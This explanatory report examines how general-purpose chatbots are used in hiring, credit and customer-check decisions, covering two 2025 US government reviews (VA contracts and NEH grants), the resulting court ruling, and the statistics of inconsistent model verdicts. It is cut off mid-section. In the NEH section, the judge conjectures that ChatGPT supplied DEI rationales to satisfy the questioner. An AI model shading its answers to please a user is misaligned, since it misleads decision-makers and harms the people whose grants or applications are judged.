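# General-purpose chatbots in hiring, lending and customer-check decisions: how they fail, what people can contest, and how to audit them

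## What a chatbot does inside a decision process

A large language model is a computer program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to draft letters, write code and answer questions, and organisations have begun to use them in consequential decisions, which grant or deny someone something important, such as a job, a loan or a bank account. An employer can give a model a stack of job applications and ask which candidates to shortlist. A lender can give it a loan file, and a bank can give it a new customer's papers.

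The models are general-purpose, meaning that a developer trained them for many tasks and the deployer uses them without adapting them to the decision at hand. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model to decide about people, and it is usually a different company from the developer. A decision pipeline is the sequence of steps from a person's file to the outcome, with some steps performed by software and others by people. A model can take over almost any step, and the consequences of an error depend a good deal on which one.

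### Screening job applications

Most large employers use an applicant tracking system, software that collects applications, builds a profile of each candidate and moves candidates from stage to stage. A recruiter or a program compares each résumé with the required and preferred qualifications in the employer's job description, and the candidates who pass go on to interviews.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a reference design that uses a language model for the comparing step. Software collects and prepares the candidate's materials. The employer supplies the job requirements, the screening rules that determine who moves forward, and permissions that set who may change a rule or grant an exception. The model then compares the résumé with the requirements and returns an answer in the form the employer has chosen (the decision interface), such as a yes or no, a score,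 a verdict on each qualification or a ranking of several candidates. The system records the answer, and then either a recruiter reviews it or another program acts on it, so the same "yes" may need human approval at one company and trigger an automatic selection at another.

Suppose a job requires three years of bookkeeping, and a candidate writes that she kept the accounts of a family restaurant from 2019 to 2023. Recognising that this meets the requirement takes interpretation, and a filter that searches for the word "bookkeeping" would miss her. Deciding that two years is enough changes the rule, a power that Roy and colleagues reserve for authorised people. It is hard to keep interpreting the rule separate from changing it with a language model, because the rule, the résumé and any request for an exception can all reach the model as ordinary prose. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a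 chat window gets little more than the comparison, with no permissions, often no stored record, and perhaps no written rule.

### Approving credit

A consumer lender starts by collecting an application, confirming the applicant's identity and obtaining a credit report. It verifies income from payslips or bank statements. It then estimates the probability that the applicant will default, using a statistical model that the lender or a supplier has fitted to the outcomes of past loans. Lending rules add further limits, such as a maximum share of income that can go to debt payments. The lender approves the application, refuses it or refers it to a human underwriter. In the United States, a refused applicant has a right to specific reasons for the refusal.

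The online textbook chapter *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* gives language models supporting tasks and leaves the estimate of default risk to a fitted model. A language model can turn payslips, bank statement memos and the applicant's explanation of why she wants the money into data for the score. It can also find the passage of a policy manual that answers an employee's question. After a refusal, once a separate method has identified the factors that drove the score, it can turn their codes into a letter the applicant will understand. It does not choose who gets the loan in any of these roles. The chapter's main technical reason is that a language model's internal probabilities are predictions about the next piece of text, not measured rates of repayment. A lender would have to check them against actual defaults before relying on them.

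A lender can also skip all this, give the model the whole file and ask for a decision. The chapter describes classification by an unfitted model as the easiest arrangement to set up and the hardest to validate, because the output has no established relationship to the lender's own loan outcomes.

### Checking customers

Banks must establish who their customers are and how likely each is to be involved in money laundering or other financial crime, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC). The bank collects an identity document and checks that it is genuine and belongs to the applicant. It then searches for the applicant's name on sanctions lists, which name people and firms the law bars it from serving, and often in news reports about crime. If a similar name triggers an alert, an analyst has to work out whether it refers to the applicant. The bank then assigns a risk rating and opens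 the account, asks for more documents or declines. Once an account is open, the bank continues to monitor the customer's transactions.

In its *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU regulator, asks banks separately which AI techniques they use to verify identity, monitor transactions and profile customers' risk. A language model could be used in each of these activities, in roles similar to those in hiring and lending.

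| Role of the model | Job applications | Credit | Customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts | Skills and employment dates from a résumé | Income from payslips | Name and birth date from a passport |
| Matching records | Résumé against job requirements | Stated income against bank statements | Customer against sanctions lists and news |
| Scoring | Suitability for the job | Risk of default | Risk of financial crime |
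| Recommending | Shortlist or reject | Approve, refuse or refer | Dismiss an alert or pass it on |
| Writing reasons | Note to the recruiter | Refusal letter | Note on a closed alert |

Errors are easier to find in some of these roles than in others. An analyst can check an extracted birth date against the passport in seconds. No document can confirm a suitability score of 72. The employer can only compare scores with the later performance of the people it hired, and it never observes how the rejected candidates would have done.

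### Task-specific and general-purpose systems

Software shaped decisions like these long before chatbots existed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, compared the older systems with the new models in a presentation to Colorado legislators, *Consequential decision making and general-purpose AI*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Joint Technology Committee* page lists it for December 16, 2025.

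Venkatasubramanian's example of an older system is one that predicts how likely a child is to be in foster care two years after the first report to the authorities. It has one defined target, and its builders normally use data collected for that task. The inputs make sense to people in the field, such as the number of mental health check-ins a parent has had in the past year. An evaluator can wait two years and compare the predictions with the number of children in care, and another evaluator can repeat the test. He told the legislators that such systems have many problems, but that agencies have ways to decide whether to use one and to reduce the harm, including data-quality tests and bias mitigation.

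Developers train a general-purpose model to converse and to be broadly useful, so it has no single target to test against, and almost any text can serve as its input. Venkatasubramanian also points to scale. He counts 137 parameters in COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and 175 billion in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The comparison is loose, because the COMPAS figure counts questions about the defendant while the GPT-3 figure counts numerical weights inside the model. Still, a lawyer can object to the use of a defendant's zip code, one of Venkatasubramanian's examples of a COMPAS parameter, but can't usefully object to an individual weight in GPT-3.

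Evaluators can test a general-purpose model for a specific task once an employer has fixed the prompt, the inputs, the form of the answer, the thresholds and the permissions, because the model is then part of a configured system that has a task. The slides' claim that general-purpose tools "cannot be evaluated" with respect to a specific task is therefore too strong if it covers every use of them. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of résumés in which one candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and some more, and checks which one the model selects. According to the paper, a good score on such pairs is necessary for sound screening but does not prove it. The results apply only to the configuration tested, so an employer that rewrites the prompt or switches from scores to rankings has a different system to test.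 This is why Roy and colleagues treat readiness as a property of the whole arrangement and not of the model alone.

Venkatasubramanian concludes that general-purpose models are acceptable where the stakes are low, as in summarising documents, where someone can verify the output independently, as with computer code, or where a broader accountability framework surrounds the work, as in drug discovery. For consequential decisions, he would allow them only if evaluators can test them reliably and reproducibly for the specific task, with a clear understanding of the range of inputs. The deployer must also offer explanations and recourse (a way for the affected person to get a wrong decision changed). He notes that research is ongoing. These conditions are demanding because a deployer acts on each answer and so needs decision-grade reliability, meaning accuracy that it can repeat and check case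 by case.

The usual reply is that language models can process free text. An ordinary credit scorecard takes only numbers and categories. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* states that roughly two-thirds of the information an experienced underwriter uses is unstructured, but it cites no source for the figure. An applicant who missed payments during a hospital stay can explain this in one sentence, but a standard scorecard has no field for it. A keyword filter creates the same problem for the bookkeeper in the family restaurant. Keeping language models out therefore has a drawback too, unless a person has time to read everything.

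This is a good argument for letting a model extract facts, but a weaker one for letting it make the decision. The lender can use the model to find the mention of the hospital stay, then ask for proof and leave the decision to the fitted score, the written rule and an underwriter. Employers can't separate the two tasks as easily, because many have no fitted score to put the facts into, and most of the work in hiring is judging what applicants have written.

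Lawmakers have tended to discuss automated decision systems and frontier models separately. *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025), a California State Assembly background paper for legislators, describes automated decision systems as relatively simple tools that make predictions for a narrow purpose. It describes frontier models as cutting-edge systems that have very different capabilities and fail in very different ways. A chatbot that screens applicants uses a frontier model for a narrow purpose.

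### Grounding: the same file with and without the facts

Even a capable chatbot can only assess the information it is given. Grounding means supplying the chatbot with the verified records and the written rule that the decision depends on, and basing its answer on them.

In an invented example, a loan applicant states an income of $5,000 a month, pays $1,400 a month on other debts, and wants a loan that would add $400 a month. The lender gives a chatbot these figures and asks whether to approve the loan. Debt payments would take 36% of the stated income, and the chatbot may well describe this as affordable and recommend approval in a fluent paragraph. That recommendation would rest on an income the chatbot hasn't verified and a standard of affordability the lender didn't provide.

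Now the lender adds payroll records, which show that the applicant's income is $4,200, and its written lending rule. The rule requires staff to refer any application to an underwriter if debt payments would exceed 40% of verified income. The payments of $1,800 are 43% of $4,200, so the file goes to the underwriter. The applicant's circumstances and the model are the same as before.

The model needed both the rule and the payroll records. With the rule but only the stated income, the file would pass at 36%. With the payroll records but no rule, the model could calculate the right percentage but would have no limit to compare it with, so its verdict might change with the wording of the question. Deployers sometimes ask for verdicts without supplying a rule, as US officials did in reviews of Veterans Affairs contracts and humanities grants.

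Grounding often works by retrieval. A search program finds the relevant passages in the lender's policy documents and inserts them into the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them. According to *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, such a system takes more effort to build than a bare prompt but less to validate, because an examiner can check its answers against the source. The model can still misapply a passage, for example by citing the 40% limit but getting the arithmetic wrong. A line of ordinary code will apply a rule this explicit the same way every time, so the model only has to read the payslip.

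### How common the practice is

Survey estimates of adoption vary widely, partly because most surveys ask about "AI", which covers chatbots, old résumé parsers and much else. In hiring, the most informative figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026* by SHRM, a US association for human resources staff, which surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025. Of these, 39% said their HR departments used AI, and 27% reported using it in recruiting. Adoption was 60% among the largest organisations and 33% among small ones. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés, writing job advertisements and scheduling interviews among the most common recruiting uses.

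Other estimates are much higher. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports a poll for Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools. In that poll, 79% of 1,000 hiring managers said their companies use AI somewhere in hiring, mainly for administrative and early-stage tasks. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a news item from an accountants' association, adds that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before any human sees them. It does not name the survey's sponsor, so the figure is best treated as an unverified claim. Castleman and colleagues repeat an estimate of roughly 90% of employers but qualify it with "allegedly". SHRM also has a commercial interest because it sells AI training, but a high figure would serve that interest better, which makes its comparatively low one more credible.

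None of these percentages is for general-purpose models alone. Castleman and colleagues hypothesise that many organisations, including government agencies and smaller companies, use such models for hiring without customising them. They also cite anecdotal evidence that individual recruiters do this without their employer's approval.

*The Impact of Large Language Models in Finance* (Maple, Sabuncuoglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023 UK financial firms were mostly exploring language models for low-risk work such as searching for information, not for automating business decisions. A year later, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that foundation models, the broad class that includes large language models, made up 17% of all AI uses in the sector. By September 2025, the EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments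 sector* (2025) reported that 92% of EU banks deployed some form of AI, and that 55% of surveyed banks used general-purpose or "agentic" AI, which can carry out actions with some autonomy, in processes that involve consumers.

That 55% is documented use, but EBA's list of uses does not include credit decisions, which appear only among the uses of AI in general. The most common uses on the list are flagging suspicious activity, which comes close to the customer checks described above, helping call-centre staff and answering customers' questions. Supervisors seem to expect this to change. EBA's 2026 questionnaire to 85 banks included general-purpose AI as a possible answer for credit scoring. EBA's *Risk Assessment Report* (2026) reports that banks are adopting AI faster and lists bias, poor data and reliance on outside providers among the risks. In Britain, Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England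 and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that a forum of regulators and firms is to examine credit assessment as one of the high-stakes areas where new "edge cases" arise.

Private use is hard to observe. Castleman and colleagues blame business secrecy for the lack of reliable statistics on hiring, and *Large Language Models for Credit Risk* describes the record of language models in lending as mostly internal to the firms. A software supplier can build a general-purpose model into a product under its own brand, so even the deployer's staff may not know what produced a score. An employee who uses a personal chatbot account leaves no trace in the company's systems. The applicant sees an outcome and perhaps a letter, and neither necessarily reveals that a model was involved. Deployers often have little to disclose. In SHRM's survey, 56% of HR professionals said that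 their organisations do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

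## Missing records and undefined rules: two US government reviews

Deployers rarely publish the prompts behind their decisions, but the prompts and many of the answers from two US government reviews in 2025 are now public. In both reviews, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump created in January 2025, used a general-purpose model to help choose which existing contracts or grants to cancel. An engineer posted his code online during one review, and a federal court made the government hand over its files on the other. Outsiders can therefore trace a bad answer back to the step that produced it.

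### The Veterans Affairs contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides health care to more than 9 million veterans through 170 hospitals and about 1,200 clinics, and it pays private companies for services that range from internet access to blood analysis. In February 2025, an executive order gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The VA has about 76,000 contracts. DOGE enlisted Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished a first version of his contract-review program on his second day, using AI to help write it.

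ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, obtained the code and the resulting list, and asked half a dozen experts in AI and government procurement to examine them. The program sent each contract to an older OpenAI model twice, first to extract details such as the contract number and total value, and then to judge whether the VA could cancel it. The program labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning that the model had judged that the VA could cancel them.

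In both passes, the model saw only the first 10,000 characters of the document, about 2,500 words. The opening pages of these contracts contain little more than summary information, so the model often judged a service without reading its description. It could also miss reasons to cancel. Lavingia's prompt told the model to flag contracts connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but it flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages were unlikely to contain such information, so the low count is poor evidence of how many such contracts the VA had. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA was already paying for. The limit still puzzled the experts, since OpenAI offers models that accept more than 50 times as much text.

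In the first pass, the model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, but ProPublica found that some were worth as little as $35,000. At $34 million each, those contracts alone would have totaled more than $37 billion. Sorting the list by value would have shown the same figure over a thousand times.

ProPublica calls these values hallucinated, meaning that the model made them up, but it identifies two more ordinary causes. Sometimes the program gave the model an old version of the contract, with an outdated amount, and sometimes the model copied an irrelevant number from the page. A more capable model would probably choose the right number more often, but it would still report the outdated amount if given an old contract. The VA didn't need a model for this step, because USASpending, a public database of federal spending, already has accurate contract information. Waldo Jaquith,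 a former Obama appointee who once oversaw the Treasury Department's IT contracting, called the VA's approach lazy and said it sacrificed accuracy for speed.

Lavingia also gave the model the same general instructions in both passes, so the prompt for finding a contract number included material on DEI and on which services to cancel. The experts warned that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model and that adding more can worsen the problem. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected the wrong values, and ProPublica does not link any particular cancellation to a wrong value. The errors were still avoidable, because the deployer used a model's reading of a document instead of a reliable record.

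One contract shows how a failed extraction could turn into a recommendation to cancel. The model returned "not found" for every field, then labelled the contract munchable in the second pass. The reason given in its output was a lack of evidence of direct clinical support and an assumption that the contract covered administrative work. The contract actually paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, at VA medical centres, including three sites in Maryland. It described the lifts as "critical safety devices". A line of ordinary code could have sent every contract with empty fields to a person, but Lavingia's program had no effective check of this kind, and a missing record counted against the contractor.

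### What counts as patient care

The model would have lacked a clear rule even with the full text of every contract. Lavingia's main instruction was to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. He did not define "core medical/benefits" or explain what would make a consultant necessary. He also gave the model no information about how the VA works or which contracts federal law requires. Nearly every justification the model wrote included some form of the phrase "direct patient care".

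The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices because internet access was several steps removed from clinical care and VA staff could probably provide it themselves. The first reason is true if "direct" means treatment by a doctor or nurse. But if it also covers the services a hospital needs to care for patients, the contracts should stay. The model also flagged a central part of the VA's own procurement system.

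Another instruction told the model to "distinguish" between two kinds of service. It didn't specify which kind to keep, as Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, pointed out. The model flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". In one of these cases, its explanation described the work as essential to accurate medical records and billing.

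The prompt was more explicit about work that the VA could bring in-house, listing tasks that VA staff could supposedly take over easily. The model flagged more than 500 contracts on that basis. It was mostly following its instructions, and the instructions were the problem. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies governments' use of AI, said that some of the listed services are cheaper to buy from outside and that taking them over could draw staff away from patients. Whether the VA can do a job itself also depends on who works there, and a contract with an outside company doesn't include that information. At the time, the VA had a hiring freeze, and the administration aimed to cut about 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 employees. Lavingia acknowledged that some of the work might be better left to contractors.

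He also asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable, without telling it how to decide. Jaquith said this is hard even for a person. To judge the price of a maintenance contract, a reviewer would need the prices of comparable contracts, but the model had only the opening pages of a single contract.

Lavingia revised the prompt as he went along. ProPublica found that the only clarifications made in response to past errors dealt with cases in which the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought one passage probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that the program was not aggressive enough. A review like this can miss a wasteful contract or flag a necessary one. If the developer adds instructions only after the model misses wasteful contracts, it will tend to flag more contracts with each revision, including more that the VA needs. To find and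 correct wrong flags, Lavingia would have had to show a sample of flagged contracts to people who knew what the services were for, and then change the prompt based on their answers.

### How the VA used the list

Lavingia conceded that his program made mistakes, which he blamed on a lack of time and proper tools. His main defence was that the list was only a starting point. He gave it to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top, and said the department cancelled nothing without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. He also argued that nobody could review that many contracts by hand in 30 days. That is a fair reason to use software to decide which contracts people should read first, although the VA could have sorted them by value or type with the public database.

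The department also defended the use of AI. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent". He later told ProPublica that career experts responsible for the contracts, senior leaders and contracting officials had all taken part in the decisions, and that the cancellations would not harm veterans' care.

The public evidence is too limited to confirm or refute this. By June 2025, ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another was for analysing blood samples for a VA research project. The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in total, while Democrats on the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs counted 655 and complained that the department's own lists were incomplete and full of errors. The cancellation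 of a contract that the model had labelled does not prove that the label led to it, because a reviewer could have reached the same decision independently.

Some signs suggest that staff had little room to object. Employees told ProPublica that earlier in the year, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to end, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. These events predate Lavingia's program, so they are only indirect evidence about the review of his list. Many employees also said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. The section "Stated reasons and human reviewers" covers research on how well people catch a model's mistakes.

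The VA may extend its use of AI from contracts to disability claims. It receives more than 2 million of these claims a year and takes 130 days on average to decide one. In March 2025, a senior VA official wrote to DOGE about the claims. The VA had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days in a small pilot, and the official hoped to raise that share to 30% with AI, other automation and changes to the process. A missing record there could leave a veteran without a benefit.

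### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that has funded research, archives, museums and education since 1965. Outside experts and NEH staff assess each application, then a council of private citizens with expertise in the humanities advises the agency's chair, who decides. In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, lost a $60,000 grant for a book about a temple theft and the antiquities trade four weeks before the grant period was to begin. According to her complaint, NEH had required her to take a year's leave for the project.

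Scholars and academic associations sued, and the case revealed how DOGE had chosen the grants. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. NEH staff first rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology", the subjects of recent executive orders. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two DOGE employees in their twenties with no background in the humanities or grant administration, then took over. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "equality" and compiled a list of what he called the "Craziest Grants".

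Fox used ChatGPT on grants that NEH staff had rated "not applicable", to find more that DOGE could cancel. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, published the exhibits from the case. According to ACLS (2026), Fox submitted 1,162 short descriptions from the NEH database, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with "Yes" or "No", add a brief explanation and keep the whole answer under 120 characters. For grants that the staff had already flagged, he marked them all as DEI without relying on ChatGPT.

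Fox never defined DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted that he was unsure how it interpreted the term. The executive order on DEI contained no definition either, according to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The words "at all" broadened the question further, because even a slight connection would justify a "Yes". ChatGPT had only a short description of each project. Full applications and NEH's assessments of them existed, but Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox consulted neither.

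Some of the answers had little to do with any ordinary meaning of DEI. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for each of these projects:

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation, in brief |
|---|---|
| Digitising recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing cultural heritage promotes DEI |
| Restoring Albany's oldest surviving Dutch colonial building | The work celebrates Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
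| Publishing an edition of inscribed laws from ancient Rome | The edition contributes to understanding Roman history and law |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes | A summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |
| A museum's work on fine metalwork | Education about metalwork promotes understanding and inclusivity |

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call the grants DEI, and supplied them to satisfy him. This is a plausible conjecture, and testing it would require running the same descriptions with a neutral question and comparing the answers. The wording of the question is enough to explain the answers for some grants. For example, a whaling museum had described its planned exhibition as "inclusive", which is a weak connection to DEI but enough if any connection counts. The wording doesn't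 explain the answer about the Roman laws.

Other projects did concern groups that have faced discrimination. One was a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people during Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because the event had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, but Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman at the time, did not think the project was DEI.

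### Flagged by the model, cancelled by officials

ChatGPT did not select all of the cancelled grants. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon counts 1,057 grants that the government cancelled because it had identified them as related to DEI. That number combines NEH staff ratings with ChatGPT's answers, so it is not a count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers or of its errors.

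That leaves roughly 420 grants that officials cancelled on other grounds. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear that they also wanted to end grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities. On the day the two men first met NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants" that listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate".

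The totals suggest that a "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. If all 40 or so surviving grants were among those not classed as DEI, as Cavanaugh's testimony implies, officials still cancelled about nine in ten of the grants in that group. McDonald objected in an email on April 1, asking DOGE to spare projects whose listed "DEI Rationale" made clear that they had no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so a more accurate answer from the model would not have saved these grants.

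The final choices were also hard to reconcile. DOGE kept a project on the records of the Council of Jewish Federations but cancelled several on Jewish experiences of the Holocaust. It kept a grant to add 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to *Encyclopedia Virginia* but cancelled other grants it associated with inclusiveness. McDonald could not explain why DOGE kept either grant. Because officials made the final choices, this inconsistency is not evidence that ChatGPT answered similar questions differently.

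Grant recipients could not have learned any of this from the notices they received. Fox sent the notices under McDonald's name. One version said that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and failed to comply with the grant terms, and it mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. McDonald didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and the government's first 27 court documents didn't mention it either. The evidence emerged only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

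### The ruling of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for the scholars and associations without a trial, on three grounds. First, Congress had given control of NEH grants to the agency's chair, working with its council, and had given DOGE none. The government argued that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the final decision. McMahon rejected this, in part because McDonald had written to Fox that "it's your decision". She held that the cancellations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the officials' legal powers.

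She also found that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The grants supported the recipients' own work, and the government had withdrawn the money because it associated that work with a disfavoured viewpoint or with the Biden administration. The government argued that it has no duty to fund all speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants, but not that it may punish people for a viewpoint by taking back grants they already hold.

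The third ground was equal protection under the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government's power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race, religion or sex. McMahon found that Fox's keywords and ChatGPT's explanations had sorted grants by these characteristics. Fox had not told ChatGPT to avoid using them. According to the ruling, the explanations showed that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had answered "Yes" solely because a project involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. When a lawyer asked Fox why the Colfax documentary counted as DEI, he answered, "It's focused on a singular race."

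The government suggested that any discrimination by viewpoint came from ChatGPT, not from the government. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that the court could not treat the two as separate actors. DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant that he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. The section "Who is responsible for the decision" covers responsibility for a model's output more generally.

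The ruling does not prohibit agencies from using chatbots. McMahon wrote that the incoherence of many classifications made no difference to the First Amendment claim, because DOGE had set out to eliminate disfavoured ideas. The government would have had the same constitutional problem even if ChatGPT had identified DEI projects perfectly. McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn arbitrary agency decisions. Those claims came closest to the issue of whether an agency may cancel a grant based on a one-line answer to an undefined question.

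McMahon barred the government from enforcing the cancellations, ordered it to rescind them and prohibited it from giving the money to others. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on July 6, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. On August 5, McMahon ordered that 2.5% of the grant money stay in reserve for possible lawyers' fees. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August.

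### Missing facts and a missing rule

The errors in the two reviews have different causes, and a better model would help with only some of them. They look alike on a spreadsheet because each appears as a wrong label next to a confident explanation.

| Error | What the model lacked | What a better model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a contract from its opening pages | The rest of the contract | Read all of it, if the deployer supplies it |
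| Reporting an outdated contract value | The current record | Little, unless it can consult the database |
| Flagging the ceiling lifts | Any details of the service | Report that it cannot judge, if the program allows that answer |
| Flagging office internet service | A definition of "direct patient care" | Guess more sensibly at the meaning |
| Calling concert recordings DEI | A definition of DEI | Reject the most far-fetched connections |
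| Calling the Colfax documentary DEI | A definition of DEI | Nothing that would settle the disagreement |

Missing facts can usually be found. The contract stated the purpose of the ceiling lifts, and a public database listed the value of each contract. Errors caused by missing facts have become easier to prevent, because newer models can read much longer documents and deployers can connect them to databases. The deployer still has to supply the records or give the model access to them. It must also let the model leave a question unanswered, which Fox ruled out by requiring answers to begin with "Yes" or "No".

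When nobody has defined a term such as "DEI" or "direct patient care", the model has to choose a meaning, and a better model will probably choose one closer to ordinary usage. That would have helped the Boston Symphony Orchestra, at least at this step, but it would not have settled the Colfax case, because Fox and McDonald disagreed about whether the documentary was DEI and no written definition showed which of them was right. A better model might have given the same answer every time, but that would not have shown that it was applying the rule the government intended. Someone with the authority to set the rule has to define it before the model can apply it.

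Congress had already done part of that work for the humanities grants. It had instructed NEH to support projects that reflect the diversity of American culture, and to give particular regard to scholars and institutions that have traditionally been underrepresented. It had also made the consequences for existing grants depend on whether recipients had met the purposes of their awards. McMahon found nothing to indicate that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the law. If they had started from it, they would have needed each recipient's progress and financial reports, and they would have asked ChatGPT whether the recipient had done the work.

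## Why reliable conversation is not reliable decision-making

Full records and a written rule would have prevented many of the errors in the two government reviews, but they would not have ensured that the same contract got the same verdict every time. A chatbot can be useful in conversation without that consistency because the user can notice a bad answer. Someone who asks whether a loan looks affordable can question the reply, add a missing figure or ask again. In a decision pipeline, a program acts on the answer by moving the application to the rejected pile, and the applicant, who knows the most about the case, never sees the exchange.

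To be reliable enough for decisions, a configured system therefore has to give the same verdict whenever the relevant facts are the same. The deployer also has to know how often the system is wrong, and on what kinds of case. If a file doesn't contain enough information, the system must be able to report this, and someone must then deal with the file. Finally, the deployer needs a record complete enough to run the decision again, for example when an applicant appeals.

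### The arithmetic of repeated decisions

Suppose a model approves a particular application with probability q each time it processes the file. The probability that the first run approves and the second refuses is q(1 − q), and the reverse is equally likely, so two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.9, this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Even an applicant whom the model approves nine times out of ten would get different outcomes in almost one pair of runs in five.

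Small error rates also add up. A step that is 97% accurate makes 1,500 errors in 50,000 files. If a pipeline has five such steps and their errors are independent, about 7,000 people (14%) have at least one error in their file. In a conversation, each user might notice the errors that affect them.

An obvious remedy is to run each file several times and take the majority verdict. The table shows the effect of three independent runs.

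| Chance of approval on one run | Chance that two runs disagree | Chance that a majority of three approves | Chance that two such majorities disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 48% | 65% | 46% |
| 90% | 18% | 97% | 5% |
| 99% | 2% | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Running the model several times and taking a majority vote works well when it gives the same answer 90% of the time, but does almost nothing at 60%. Voting therefore helps least with the borderline applicants whose results vary the most. With enough runs, even a 60% leaning towards approval would become a nearly certain approval. But voting only makes the model's most common answer more common, so if the applicant should have been refused, more runs would make the wrong decision more likely.

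Voting can therefore improve one model and not another, even when both have the same average accuracy. If a model judges every file correctly in nine runs out of ten, taking the majority answer from three runs raises its accuracy from 90% to 97%. Another model might always be right on 90% of files and always wrong on the rest, perhaps because it misreads foreign qualifications. Voting leaves its accuracy at 90%, and its perfect consistency could reassure a deployer that never compares its answers with the correct ones.

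Using several models should help more if they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would have matched only a third of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. These results may not carry over to loan files, but they are a reason to test a panel of models for shared errors before relying on it.

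### One complaint in 36 styles

When two people describe the same problem in different words, they should get the same decision. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), Colin Priest of UNSW Sydney measured how much decisions depend on wording. Priest took complaints about financial companies from a public US database and had two models rewrite each one in 36 styles, with instructions to keep every fact. Each style was a different combination of age (two options), kind of place (three), level of education (two) and socioeconomic status (three). The main results come from 1,000 complaints that Priest held back until after registering the main hypotheses.

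Three systems then chose a remedy for each version: no action, a non-monetary step such as correcting a record, or money. Two were general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, returns a probability for each option instead of written text.

The study separates two problems that audits often combine. Group disparity is a systematic difference in outcomes between groups whose cases are otherwise alike. Arbitrariness is a change in one person's outcome caused by something irrelevant, such as wording, the order of the options or running the same case again.

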